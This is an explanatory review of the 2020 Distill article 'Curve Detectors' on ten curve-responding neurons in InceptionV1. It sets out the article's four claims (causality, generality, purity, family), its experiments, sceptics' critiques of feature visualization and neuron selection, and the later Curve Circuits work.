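# "Curve Detectors" (Cammarata et al., 2020): do ten neurons in InceptionV1 really detect curves?

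## The dispute over meaningful neurons and what the article claims

*Curve Detectors* is a research article by Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh, Shan Carter, Ludwig Schubert, Michael Petrov and Chris Olah, then a team at the AI company OpenAI. It appeared in June 2020 in Distill, an online machine-learning journal. The article studies InceptionV1, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories. One early layer of the network contains ten neurons that respond to curves, each to curves facing a different way. *Curve Detectors* argues that these neurons detect the curves themselves, rather than something that tends to accompany curves in photographs.

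The ten neurons are a tiny part of InceptionV1, which has about 10,000. The authors spent months on them because researchers disagreed about whether single neurons in such networks stand for anything a person could name. Someone might eventually read a network piece by piece, as a programmer reads code, but only if single neurons do stand for such things. "Curve Detectors" was the first of three articles on the curve neurons in the Circuits thread, a series that Distill asked readers to treat as early-stage exploratory research.

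### Neurons, layers and training

An artificial neuron is a small calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the weight, and adds up the results together with a constant, the bias:

z = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

The inputs a₁ to aₙ are the outputs of neurons in the previous layer, or pixel values if the neuron is in the first layer. The sum z is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron outputs z if z is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU (rectified linear unit). A neuron "fires" when its pre-activation is above zero. An active neuron in the earlier layer raises the later neuron's pre-activation if the weight between them is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative.

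InceptionV1 is a convolutional neural network (CNN). Each neuron takes its input from a small window, and the network repeats that neuron, with the same weights, at every position across the image. "Ten neurons" therefore means ten sets of weights, each of which produces a grid of values for a given photograph, one for each position. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compare this repetition to the visual cortex, where different cells respond to the same line orientation at different places on the retina.

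*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1 under the name GoogLeNet. The network had 22 layers and set a new state of the art in that year's ImageNet competition. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and the version most researchers use for training has about 1.3 million of them in 1,000 categories, such as "tabby cat" and "Indian elephant". During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the network's weights so that the right category gets a higher score. No category is for curves, and nothing in the procedure rewards a neuron for finding them. If curve detectors exist in InceptionV1, they arose as a by-product of learning to classify photographs. Cammarata and colleagues thought this remarkable, since finding curves in natural photographs is hard for hand-written software too.

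The ten neurons are in layer mixed3b, or 3b for short, which "Curve Detectors" counts as the fifth layer. The first five layers together have 1,056 neurons.

### What researchers disagreed about in 2020

According to a familiar account of deep learning, each layer combines features from the previous layer into more abstract ones, such as edges into wheels and windows, and then wheels and windows into cars. If so, it is unsurprising that a neuron would have a meaning. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) found evidence of such neurons in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. They trained a network on 2.4 million photographs of places, without object labels. They then showed crowd workers the 60 image regions that most strongly activated each neuron and asked for a common theme. For around 60% of the neurons in each layer, the workers judged that more than three quarters of the regions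 fitted the theme. In the later layers, many of the themes were objects.

Other researchers reached very different conclusions. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, while 68.8% of those from GoogLeNet, which has the same design as InceptionV1, matched the texture. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built a network that classifies an image from small patches without using how they fit together. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the right label was among its top five guesses 87.6% of the time.

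In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) altered photographs by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that an existing network misclassified them. They then trained a new network on the altered photographs, with labels that would look wrong to a person. The new network still did well on ordinary photographs with correct labels, so it must have learned from patterns that people cannot see. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that "ears" or "a tail" are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern.

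Two further doubts came from studies of single neurons. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) switched neurons off and found that those selective for one category mattered no more to performance than unselective ones. Gale and colleagues, writing just over two weeks after *Curve Detectors* came out, re-examined supposed object detectors, some of them in GoogLeNet. They found that the most selective ones missed many images of their object, fired for many images without it, or both.

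The same six researchers had described this split in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020), the March 2020 essay that opened the Circuits thread. They wrote that many researchers regarded meaningful neurons as an almost trivial fact, while many others were deeply sceptical. They thought this was partly because people lacked clear words for the difference between an object detector and a texture detector that correlates with the object. Olah (2020) gave an example in a talk from the same year, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*. One neuron in layer 4b fires for photographs of dog heads. It might detect dog heads, snouts, or a kind of fur that grows only on the head, and dog photographs alone will not show which of these it detects.

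The sceptical evidence bears less on curves than it may seem to. Geirhos and colleagues measured which cue determines the network's final answer, and a network can contain perfectly good curve detectors but still use fur to tell a cat from an elephant. The patch experiment is more relevant. The ten neurons respond best to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, and across 33 pixels such a curve departs from a straight line by only two or three pixels. Brendel and Bethge therefore reached their score with hardly any access to curves of that size. This suggests that a classifier can do without such detectors, but it leaves open whether InceptionV1 has them.

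Later work has also weakened the texture result. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) objected in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the "texture" in the conflicting images still contained bits of local shape and covered the background as well as the object. They instead suppressed one cue at a time. A standard ResNet-50, another widely used classifier, kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed texture away, but only 28% when they cut the image into small pieces and shuffled them, which destroys local shape. Shuffling also creates edges that no photograph has, so some of that drop may come from how unusual the images look. Still, one would expect to find curve detectors in a network that relies heavily on local shape.

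### The neurons that mean several things

The authors never claimed that every neuron has a single meaning. Their own counterexample is 4e:55 (neuron 55 in the much later layer 4e), which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues discuss it in *Zoom In*.

The authors used feature visualization to check whether these have something in common, perhaps a rounded front with two bright spots. This technique starts from noise and alters an image step by step until the neuron fires as strongly as possible. The resulting images contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no shared element. They call such a neuron polysemantic, and they call a neuron that responds to only one thing pure.

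Polysemantic neurons are a serious obstacle to reading a network through its weights. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, which nobody can interpret one at a time. The appendix to *Feature Visualization*, a 2017 article by Olah, Alex Mordvintsev and Schubert, notes that other neurons like 4e:55, which react to several unrelated concepts, appear from layer 4d onwards. Olah and his colleagues suspected that the network packs more features into a layer than the layer has neurons, an idea they named superposition. In 2020 Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons quite well, with coverage of about 80% in the early layers. Those figures are the team's judgement of its own understanding, which a sceptic would question.

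### Why curves

Hardly anyone disputes that the first layer of a vision network contains edge detectors, but detectors for ears, cars and faces are more controversial. Curves are only slightly more complex than edges, so a sceptic should find curve detectors easier to accept.

Curve neurons are also convenient to study. A computer can draw curves of any radius, angle and colour, whereas a controlled set of dog heads requires a 3D model and a lot of work. And because mixed3b is close to the input, a researcher can trace a curve neuron's connections back to the pixels and look for rival explanations of its behaviour along the way.

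Olah and colleagues reported curve detectors in InceptionV1 and in every other non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, though they called their evidence across models anecdotal. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) later added support by describing curve-detecting features in the second layer of a vision transformer, a network of quite different design.

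A feature that is easy to test, such as a curve, may also be unusually tidy, so a reader can accept everything the article claims about curves and still doubt that other neurons detect ears or faces. The stated aim of "Curve Detectors" was accordingly limited to persuading sceptics that at least curve detectors exist or, failing that, finding a more precise point of disagreement.

### Four claims, and what would refute them

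Cammarata and colleagues first set aside a claim they regard as easy, which is that the image reliably contains a curve when one of these neurons fires strongly. Even a committed sceptic could agree, because a neuron that detected clock faces would pass the same test, since every round clock face has a curved rim. The authors list four further claims that they think people might contest.

The causality claim is that the neurons respond to curves themselves, not to something that correlates with curves. It would be refuted if a neuron fired as before when the curve was removed from an image but the features that usually accompany it, such as shading, texture or the spokes of a wheel, remained. It would also be refuted if the neuron did not fire in response to a curve shown alone.

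Generality means that the neurons respond to a wide variety of curves, across a broad range of radii and largely regardless of colour, brightness and texture. A neuron would fail this test if it fired for dark curves on a light ground but not for light curves on a dark one, or if it needed a particular surface beside the curve. "Curve Detectors" sets no threshold for how much a neuron's response may vary with colour, brightness or texture.

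Purity, the claim that the neurons have no meaningful secondary function, is the hardest of the four to establish because it requires showing that something is absent. A second, unrelated kind of image that reliably activated one of them would refute it. Neuron 4e:55 shows how purity differs from causality. Cat faces make it fire, so it could pass the causal test as a cat-face detector, but it would still fail on purity because it also fires for cars.

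"Curve Detectors" qualifies this claim in two ways. It counts weak responses to straight edges and angles as a natural extension of curve detection, not as a second function, and it claims only that the evidence shows any secondary function would have to be rare. Both qualifications are reasonable, but they make the claim harder to refute than the word "purity" suggests.

The last claim, called family, is that the ten neurons together cover the full circle of orientations, with each responding best to curves at one orientation. It would count against this claim if a clear curve at some orientation activated none of the ten, or if the ten detected different things instead of rotated versions of one thing. A separate question is whether individual neurons are the right units to count. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) later argued that they give only a fractured view of one continuous representation.

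All four claims are about what the neurons respond to. The doubt that Morcos and colleagues raised about importance would remain even if they were all true, because a network could contain ten perfect curve detectors and classify photographs equally well without them.

### What counts as a curve detector

The claims depend on which neurons count as curve detectors. *Zoom In* defines the curve detectors of mixed3b as neurons that respond to curved lines and curved boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. They fire somewhat more if the two sides of the curve differ in colour, and if small lines run perpendicular to it. Olah and colleagues exclude neurons that use curves to find something more specific, such as circles, spirals or S-shapes, as well as neurons that detect straight lines or sharp corners.

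InceptionV1 has curve neurons in four successive layers. Many of those in the first two layers also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, so "Curve Detectors" concentrates on the third layer, mixed3b, where the behaviour is cleanest. That is sensible for a test case, but it means the results describe the clearest examples of curve neurons.

In the layer after mixed3b, the definition of a curve detector becomes harder to apply. Neuron 4a:406 looks at first like a detector for upward-facing curves, but it also responds at two other angles. The photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, which explains the extra responses. "Curve Detectors" concludes that the neuron is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, and offers it as an example of how subjective interpretation can be.

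The case matters for the claim of purity in particular. If 4a:406 is labelled a "curve" detector, it does not count as pure, because its responses at the other two angles are an unexplained second function, but those responses are expected if the label is "rim of a cup". Since the neuron behaves the same way under either label, whether it counts as "pure" always depends in part on the description a person has chosen.

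## The authors' case: how the neurons respond to photographs and drawn curves

Cammarata and colleagues studied the ten neurons much as a neuroscientist studies cells in the visual cortex, by presenting images and measuring how strongly each neuron fired. They used photographs from ImageNet, curves they drew themselves, and images that an optimization procedure built from scratch. Olah and colleagues had outlined seven arguments for curve detectors in March 2020, and these experiments cover the first four. The other three depend on the network's weights, which Cammarata and colleagues left to a later article.

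### Images built to make the neurons fire

Feature visualization is possible because a computer can calculate, for every pixel of an image, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise a neuron's activation. The main reason to use optimized images as well as photographs, given in *Feature Visualization*, is that optimization separates what makes a neuron fire from what merely accompanies it. A photograph of a clock contains a rim, numerals and hands whether or not the neuron responds to them, while an optimized image should contain only what raised the activation.

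The procedure produced curves every time the authors applied it to a curve neuron. The images also reflected the neurons' preference for a change of colour across the curve and for short lines perpendicular to it. The authors call the response to these lines combing and offer several explanations for it, none of them settled. Many curved objects have perpendicular lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks on a clock face, so the neurons may have learned the association during training. Combing may also be a side effect of the way the network builds curve detectors out of edge detectors. If the explanation about spokes is right, the neurons also respond, though only weakly, to something that correlates with curves.

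A single optimized image may show only one of several things that excite a neuron. *Feature Visualization* therefore adds a diversity term, which optimizes several images together and rewards them for differing. To compare the images, the method computes a table for each one, called a Gram matrix, with an entry for every pair of neurons i and j in a layer:

G[i, j] = Σ layer[x, y, i] · layer[x, y, j], summed over all positions x, y

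An entry is large when the two neurons fire strongly at the same places. The diversity term compares the tables of every two different images, a and b, treating each table as one long list of numbers:

C = − Σ (Gₐ · G_b) / (‖Gₐ‖ ‖G_b‖)

Each fraction equals 1 when two tables have the same proportions and is smaller when they differ, so raising C pushes the images apart.

The diversity term can change how a researcher interprets a neuron. Without it, the image generated for unit 143 in layer 4a had eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. With it, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the neuron responds mainly to fur. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The same method produced cats, foxes and cars for 4e:55, and more curves for the curve neurons.

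The authors count this as evidence for causality, because everything in the images is there to make the neuron fire more, and for purity, because no second kind of image appeared. But optimization finds only the strongest stimuli. A neuron that fired strongly for curves and half as strongly for fur could still produce only images of curves, a possibility the authors raise themselves. Critics later questioned how reliable such images are.

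### What excites 3b:379 in photographs

The authors used photographs to see how the neurons behave at ordinary levels of activation. They focused on one neuron, 3b:379, because some of the work was manual, and they expected the main findings to carry over to the other nine.

The average pre-activation of 3b:379 across ImageNet is about −200, so the neuron is usually well short of firing. It fires in 11% of cases. Above zero, the number of cases falls exponentially as activation rises, so strong firing is very rare.

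The authors randomly sampled images from different parts of this range. The strongest activations came from curves like those in the feature visualizations. Weakly positive values came from curves that were too flat, tilted away from the neuron's best orientation, or otherwise imperfect. Values near zero mostly came from straight lines or images without arcs, along with some curves about 45 degrees off the best orientation. The most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees off.

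The negative values are evidence that 3b:379 detects curves rather than some texture that happens to accompany them. Its lowest values come from curves facing the wrong way, so its value depends on the orientation of curves even when it does not fire. If it detected a texture, its lowest values would probably come from images that lack the texture.

Sampling the whole range also guards against the common mistake of interpreting a neuron from only the images that excite it most, since that interpretation may not fit the rest of its activity. Gorton (2024) took the same precaution in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, choosing photographs at random from ten equal intervals between zero and the highest activation.

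Cammarata then sorted over 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. The sample contained a fixed number of images from each band of 100 activation units. There were four labels:

- A curve had an orientation similar to the one in the feature visualization and crossed most of the image's width.
- An imperfect curve was similar but had at least one significant defect, such as being too flat or having an angle in the middle.
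- An opposing curve was more than 45 degrees away from the orientation in the feature visualization.
- An unrelated image had no curve.

Images with different labels mostly fell into different ranges of activation, as the authors had expected. Still, many images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves or imperfect curves also made the neuron fire.

The study examined only one neuron and used one labeller, an author who knew the hypothesis. Hiding the activations removed the most obvious source of bias, but the labeller still had to decide when a flat curve becomes a straight line. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes a more cautious procedure for judging something simpler, whether a neuron or feature made sense at all. Its authors rated examples blind, then had 16 people from outside the field do the same to reduce bias. A second labeller for 3b:379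 would have shown how much the results depended on the first.

### Clocks and faint curves

Many of the photographs that most excite 3b:379 show clocks. The labels cannot rule out that the neuron detects clocks, because its activation is a single number that does not show which part of the image produced it. The authors used attribution to address this, splitting a neuron's activation into contributions from the neurons before it.

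In general, researchers have no agreed method of attribution. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) uses a simple approximation, in which a neuron's contribution is its activation multiplied by the rate at which the output changes with that activation. Attribution is easier between neighbouring layers. A neuron's pre-activation is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations plus a bias, so each earlier neuron contributes its activation times its weight.

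Cammarata and colleagues treat the curve neurons as a case of this kind, which is nearly right. Olah and colleagues explain that the network computes these neurons in two steps, first reducing the previous layer to a smaller number of values and then combining those across a window. The team multiplies the two sets of weights together, which ignores a ReLU between the steps, so the contributions are an approximation here too.

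To turn them into a picture, the authors multiplied the activations in the previous layer, mixed3a, by the weights into 3b:379 and took the absolute values. They then used feature visualization to create the image that most excites that mixture of mixed3a neurons. Because they took absolute values, the picture also included features that had lowered the neuron's value.

The pictures showed curves, which is much more likely if the neuron responds to the rim of a clock than if it responds to the numerals or hands. The method also revealed faint curves in many images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves. After looking at hundreds of similar images, Cammarata had begun to see afterimages, the shapes that linger after staring at one kind of pattern, and found it hard to tell them from subtle curves. The authors suggest that in such cases 3b:379 is a "superhuman curve detector".

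That claim goes further than the evidence. The pictures are built from what the mixed3a neurons respond to, and some of those neurons are earlier curve detectors. If noise in a photograph activates one of them, the picture will contain a curve even though the photograph does not. Attribution is good evidence about which earlier neurons made 3b:379 fire, but showing that the labeller was wrong would have required a check that did not depend on the network, such as having several people look again at the disputed images.

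### The problem of weak firings

The labelling study used the same number of images from each band of activation, which made strong activations look far more common than they are. When the authors scaled each band to its true frequency, the strong activations became too rare to see on the chart. The neuron is silent most of the time, and when it fires, it is usually very weakly.

Worse for their case, the scaled chart seemed to put most of the images labelled as curves where the neuron was silent or barely firing. Curves are only a small share of those images, but there are so many images that the curves among them outnumber all the strong firings. As a made-up example, suppose a neuron fires strongly at 500 positions out of a million, always for curves, and is silent at 890,000. If a labeller marks 1% of the silent positions as curves, then 8,900 curves appear to leave the neuron silent,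 almost 18 times as many as make it fire strongly.

Labelling errors alone could account for that 1%, so the authors did not publish a precision-recall curve, the standard chart of what share of a detector's detections are correct and what share of the real cases it finds. Labelling errors among the images that didn't activate the neuron would have made the estimate of how many curves it detects unreliable.

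They replied that frequency may be the wrong way to weigh a neuron's behaviour, because a silent neuron passes on a zero and a weak activation usually has little effect on later layers. They therefore multiplied each activation level a by its probability p(a). The product a · p(a) is that level's contribution to the neuron's average output, or expected value.

In another invented example, a neuron fires at 100 in 10% of positions, at 1,000 in 0.5%, and not at all in the rest. The weak firings contribute 100 × 0.10 = 10 to the average, and the strong ones contribute 1,000 × 0.005 = 5. Strong firings are under 5% of all firings but contribute a third of the average.

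By this measure, curves and imperfect curves make up 55% of the output of 3b:379. The authors consider the measure conservative and think the rest may come from labelling errors and noisy images that make the neuron misfire. But 45% is a lot to explain this way. The attribution pictures suggest that some of it is mislabelling, though the authors do not estimate how much.

Expected value is also only one possible measure. As the authors note, some parts of the network pass on only the highest value in a neighbourhood (max pooling), which would make strong firings even more important. Experiments on another network, however, suggest that strong firings matter less. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set the neurons of ResNet-50 to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's predictions improved or worsened on each image. The 10% of images that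 activated a neuron most accounted for about 31% of its total effect on average, and for only 12% to 17% in the earlier layers. The figure would be 10% if every image mattered equally.

These results do not directly contradict the 55%, because Oikarinen and Weng ranked whole images by their average activation, while the figures for 3b:379 concern single positions. But the results do suggest that low activations can matter a good deal. Low activations sometimes also have a different meaning from high ones. For example, Oikarinen and Weng found a neuron late in ResNet-50 that responds strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals. Such a large second role is unlikely for 3b:379, since its weak activations in the random samples mostly came from flawed curves, though the samples cannot rule out a rare second role.

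### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

Clear curves are uncommon in ImageNet, and its photographs aren't labeled with the curves' radius or orientation. The authors therefore needed images they could control to test generality and family properly.

Cammarata et al. first took photographs that excite a curve neuron and rotated them, recording the responses of all ten neurons. A plot of a neuron's response against the angle is a tuning curve, and plotting all ten on the same axes gives a joint tuning curve. Each neuron had a roughly bell-shaped peak around its own best orientation, and as one neuron stopped firing, the next one started. This supports the claim that the ten form a family, although they cover some orientations better than others. The test also helps identify what makes the neurons fire, because rotating a photograph leaves its colours and materials the same. A neuron that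 responded to brass or to a particular shade of brown would have kept firing.

Drawn curves gave the authors more control than photographs. The method comes from neuroscience, and researchers had already tried it on artificial networks. For *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, one group showed AlexNet simple closed shapes it had earlier used to study V4, an area of the visual cortex. Some of the network's units fitted a model of how V4 neurons respond to curvature.

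Cammarata and colleagues varied the orientation and curvature of their drawings and displayed each neuron's responses as a heatmap. The strongest responses were as much as 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average on photographs. A value that extreme would practically never occur in a bell-shaped distribution. It is more likely for 3b:379, whose activations have a longer, exponential tail, but still extremely rare. The drawings that produced the strongest responses had about the same orientation and curvature as the feature visualizations.

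The neurons' responses to drawn curves are the article's most convincing evidence that curves cause them to activate. A simple drawn curve has no fur, spokes or shading, so a neuron that needed one of those would not have responded. The authors did not do the reverse experiment of erasing the curve from a photograph and leaving everything around it in place.

Gorton later repeated the drawn-curve experiment on a copy of InceptionV1, after correcting a difference in one normalization step that had significantly changed the copy's behaviour. The known curve neurons again responded to curves at particular orientations. *Structuring Sparsity*, co-written by Cammarata, also returned to drawn curves in 2026.

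The authors filled in the shapes and changed their colours, and they report that the neurons still responded, but they do not quantify how much the responses changed. The neurons also responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and partially to straight edges within a narrow band of orientations, which the authors describe as curves of infinite radius.

In the heatmaps, the region of strong response is roughly triangular. It is wide for tight curves and narrows as they flatten, because a tight curve points in more directions along its length than a gentle one. Over a length of 60 pixels, a curve with a radius of 60 pixels turns by 57 degrees, while one with a radius of 240 pixels turns by only 14. The tighter curve can therefore rotate further and still have a part at the right orientation for the neuron.

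### Angles and fragility

Since the neurons tolerate so many radii, they might respond to any shape with an edge in the right orientation. To test this, the authors drew angles, each made of two straight lines, and varied them in the same way as the curves. The heatmap showed two narrow bands of activation, one for each line, where that line lay along the tangent of the neuron's best curve. The response was strongest where the bands met, which is where the whole angle looked most like that curve.

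The authors then rounded the corner in stages until the angle became an arc. The strongest response grew at each stage, and the space between the two bands filled in to form the triangle. Straight edges excite the neurons, but a smooth arc excites them more, which one would not expect if they only detected edges. The authors could not draw every possible shape, so they chose angles as a good test case, and other alternatives to curves remain untested.

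The heatmaps also contained thin streaks, which the authors call wisps. These show that changes in orientation or curvature too small for a person to notice can shift a neuron's response by several standard deviations. The authors describe curve detectors as fragile and found the same problem in edge detectors as early as the network's second layer. They varied only the orientation and curvature of the drawings, and suspect that changing individual pixels freely would produce worse failures.

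The neurons respond to a wide range of curves, but two curves that look identical to a person can produce quite different responses. This fragility somewhat weakens the claim of generality. It also limits the claim of purity. *Feature Visualization* reports that optimization without constraints tends to produce high-frequency noise, which neurons respond to strongly but which does not occur in real photographs. There is no reason to think the curve neurons are an exception. If they are not, some images with no visible curve would make them fire strongly, and the claim of purity can only apply to the kinds of image the network normally receives.

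## The sceptics' case: misleading pictures, selected examples and doubtful importance

Much of the scepticism about this kind of research concerns the methods and habits of the whole field, and some of it does not apply to the ten curve neurons. The doubts about optimized images apply most directly, because Cammarata and colleagues used such images as evidence for two of their claims.

### Can optimized images be trusted?

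Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that researchers trust intuitive pictures too readily. A striking image of what excites a neuron encourages them to assume, often without checking, that the image represents the neuron's ordinary behaviour, that the neuron handles a distinct part of the task, and that the neuron is typical of the network.

To show how the first assumption can fail, they borrow an example from the researcher Ferenc Huszár. Imagine a neuron that responds to Gaussian noise, which looks like television static. Each pixel varies independently around mid-grey. Suppose the neuron's response rises with the probability density of an image x under this noise, where x lists how far each pixel is from grey, in standard deviations:

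p(x) ∝ exp(−‖x‖² / 2)

The density is highest at x = 0, so optimization produces a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the static that normally makes this neuron fire. For an image with n pixels, ‖x‖² is usually close to n, so a typical 100 by 100 pixel noise image is about 100 standard deviations from grey.

Researchers can identify such a neuron by comparing its optimized image with photographs that excite it. Cammarata and colleagues did this for 3b:379 and found curves at the same orientation in both, so the grey-square problem, though real, does not seem to affect this neuron.

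In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran two experiments to test how much people learn from optimized images. In the first, they showed ten people familiar with CNNs reference images for each of 45 neurons in InceptionV1, nine that activated the neuron strongly and nine that had the opposite effect. The participants then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with optimized reference images and 92% with reference photographs, where guessing would give 50%. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with reference photographs. In the second experiment, with 23 people, 13 of them laypeople, the gap was wider under the same conditions, with 72% correct for optimized images and 91% for photographs.

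Optimized images clearly helped, but ordinary photographs helped more. The comparison may favour photographs, because the questions were also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues answer that the main purpose of such methods is to explain how a network handles natural images.

Their task did not test the advantage that *Feature Visualization* claims for optimization, that it separates causes from things that merely accompany them. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task to test this. They took a photograph that strongly activated a neuron and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Anyone who knew what caused the neuron to fire should have been able to tell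 which copy activated it more.

The 323 crowd workers in the experiment chose correctly 67% of the time with optimized images and 60% with no reference images. Photographs, blurred photographs, and a mixture of photographs and optimized images all gave 66% to 67%. The mixture did about as well as photographs alone, which counts against a common defence of feature visualization, that it adds something when used alongside photographs. Always choosing the copy whose covered part had the least contrast would have scored 63%, without any knowledge of the neuron.

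These are serious results for the method, but they are weak evidence about curve neurons in particular. InceptionV1 computes the neurons of mixed3b in four parallel groups, called branches. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., Distill, 2021), as summarized in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, found all 30 of the layer's curve-related features in the 5×5 branch. Zimmermann and colleagues tested no neurons from that branch. Borowski and colleagues tested five neurons from mixed3b, but only one came from the 5×5 branch, and it was not 3b:379. The participants also spent only seconds on each question, while Cammarata and colleagues studied their neurons for months and could check their impressions.

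*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) begins by showing that someone with access to a network can fake its visualizations. In an altered InceptionV1, the visualizations of neurons in the last layer were arbitrary pictures such as the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on photographs fell by less than half a percentage point. This shows that a neuron's visualization can be completely unrelated to its ordinary behaviour, though only in a network that somebody has deliberately changed.

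Their second experiment used the unaltered network. They made visualizations for ten of its output categories and measured how similar the activations were, at each layer, to those from photographs of the same category. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of one category and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories. The visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, which include mixed3b.

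However, Geirhos and colleagues optimized these images for the last layer, so the way mixed3b processes them does not show how well an image optimized for a mixed3b neuron represents that neuron. Only four layers come before mixed3b, so such an image has fewer unusual routes by which to activate the neuron. The experiment is a reason for caution about images of curve neurons, but it does not show that they are misleading.

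The same paper also contains a mathematical argument that applies to any layer. Let f(x) be a neuron's response to an image x, and suppose someone knows only the images that give the highest and lowest responses, along with those two values. They use some rule D to predict the response to every other image. For neural networks in general, there is always a function f′ with the same highest and lowest points for which the rule fails badly:

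max over x of |f′(x) − D(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min) / 2

A person who ignored the visualization and always guessed the midpoint of the range would never be wrong by more than half the range. In the worst case, knowing the extremes adds nothing. Two neurons could have the same clean arc as their best image, even if one fired only for near-perfect arcs and the other fired for almost anything.

The proof does not establish how often training produces such neurons, which Geirhos and colleagues leave as an open problem. It does show why visualizations need extra evidence, and they recommend using them to explore rather than to confirm. "Curve Detectors" provides that evidence for 3b:379, using photographs sampled from the whole range of activation and drawn curves that vary between the best and worst cases.

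Discarding every optimized image would weaken the case for causality but not defeat it, because the case rests mostly on the drawn curves. A sceptic could object that drawings are unnatural too, and that some produced responses far above those usual for photographs. But the neurons' responses also depended on orientation in the rotated photographs, which had ordinary colours and textures.

Other parts of the case are weakened more. The attribution pictures that revealed faint curves in photographs were themselves feature visualizations, so the suggestion that 3b:379 detects curves people miss loses most of its support. The claim of purity also loses its only open-ended search for a second function, because the authors chose which shapes to draw, whereas an optimizer could have produced something they didn't expect.

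### Did the authors pick neurons to fit a story?

InceptionV1 has so many neurons and weights that a researcher looking for neurons that seem to work together will find some by chance. Critics have accused *Zoom In* of choosing neurons and connections that suggested a neat explanation, without correcting for the number of possibilities. A test with a 5% false-positive rate will wrongly accept about 50 of every 1,000 meaningless candidates.

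Sceptics also complain that curve detection is too easy a task. It is easy to guess how to build a curve detector out of edge detectors, so researchers start with a good hypothesis. People use neural networks for problems they cannot solve by guessing a design, and the failures that matter for safety are unlikely to have such obvious explanations.

Both complaints are mainly about the field as a whole. One critic who made them conceded that the work on curve neurons was thorough enough to leave hardly any plausible doubt about how those neurons work. That seems right, because an explanation that matched a neuron by chance might fit a few photographs, but it would be unlikely to predict how ten neurons respond to drawn curves at every angle.

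Selection does matter when someone generalizes from these neurons to others, but Borowski and colleagues found little difference between hand-picked and random neurons in their task. People had picked nine of their 45 neurons for being easy to interpret, and participants did slightly better on these than on the 36 random ones. The difference was not significant for optimized images or photographs separately, though a combined analysis found a small effect.

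One complaint is that curves are too obvious. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, a later article in the Circuits thread, accepts that curve detectors are natural in a vision system and presents 15 neurons in mixed3a as a less predictable case. These neurons respond to fine detail on one side and coarse, smooth patterns on the other, such as a furry animal against a blurred background. The authors had not expected to find them, which answers the worry that the method can only find what researchers already have in mind. However, the finding does not help the method explain the failures that critics care about.

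*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, January 2021) gave the most direct reply to the charge of storytelling by explaining how the network computes the curve neurons. The first layer contains simple filters for edges at particular angles. The following layers combine these into more reliable detectors of edges and lines, and then into early curve detectors. The neurons in mixed3b combine the outputs of the line and early curve detectors to detect full curves.

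The weights follow the shape of the curve. A neuron that prefers an arch has positive weights from detectors of horizontal lines near the top of its window, from detectors of lines that rise to the right on its left side, and from detectors of lines that fall to the right on its right side. At each point, the favoured line is the tangent to the arch. Detectors of curves facing the other way have negative weights, so a U shape lowers the neuron's value. This explains why curves facing the wrong way gave 3b:379 its lowest values on photographs. The other curve neurons have roughly the same pattern, rotated.

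An explanation of this kind could still have been invented after the fact. *Curve Circuits* tested it by building a second network, using a small program to set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers according to the ideas above instead of copying the trained values. The paper reports that, when both networks were shown the same drawn curves, the hand-made neurons approximated the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations.

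If the account of the weights were badly wrong, a network built from it would probably not have worked. The match does not prove that InceptionV1 uses exactly the same method, since two different circuits can respond similarly to the same drawings. The hand-made detectors also worked poorly with colour and texture. The explanation therefore accounts for the neurons' preference for curves of a certain orientation, but not for all of the generality that *Curve Detectors* claims. The trained neurons' ability to work across so many surfaces must come partly from weights that the simple account leaves out.

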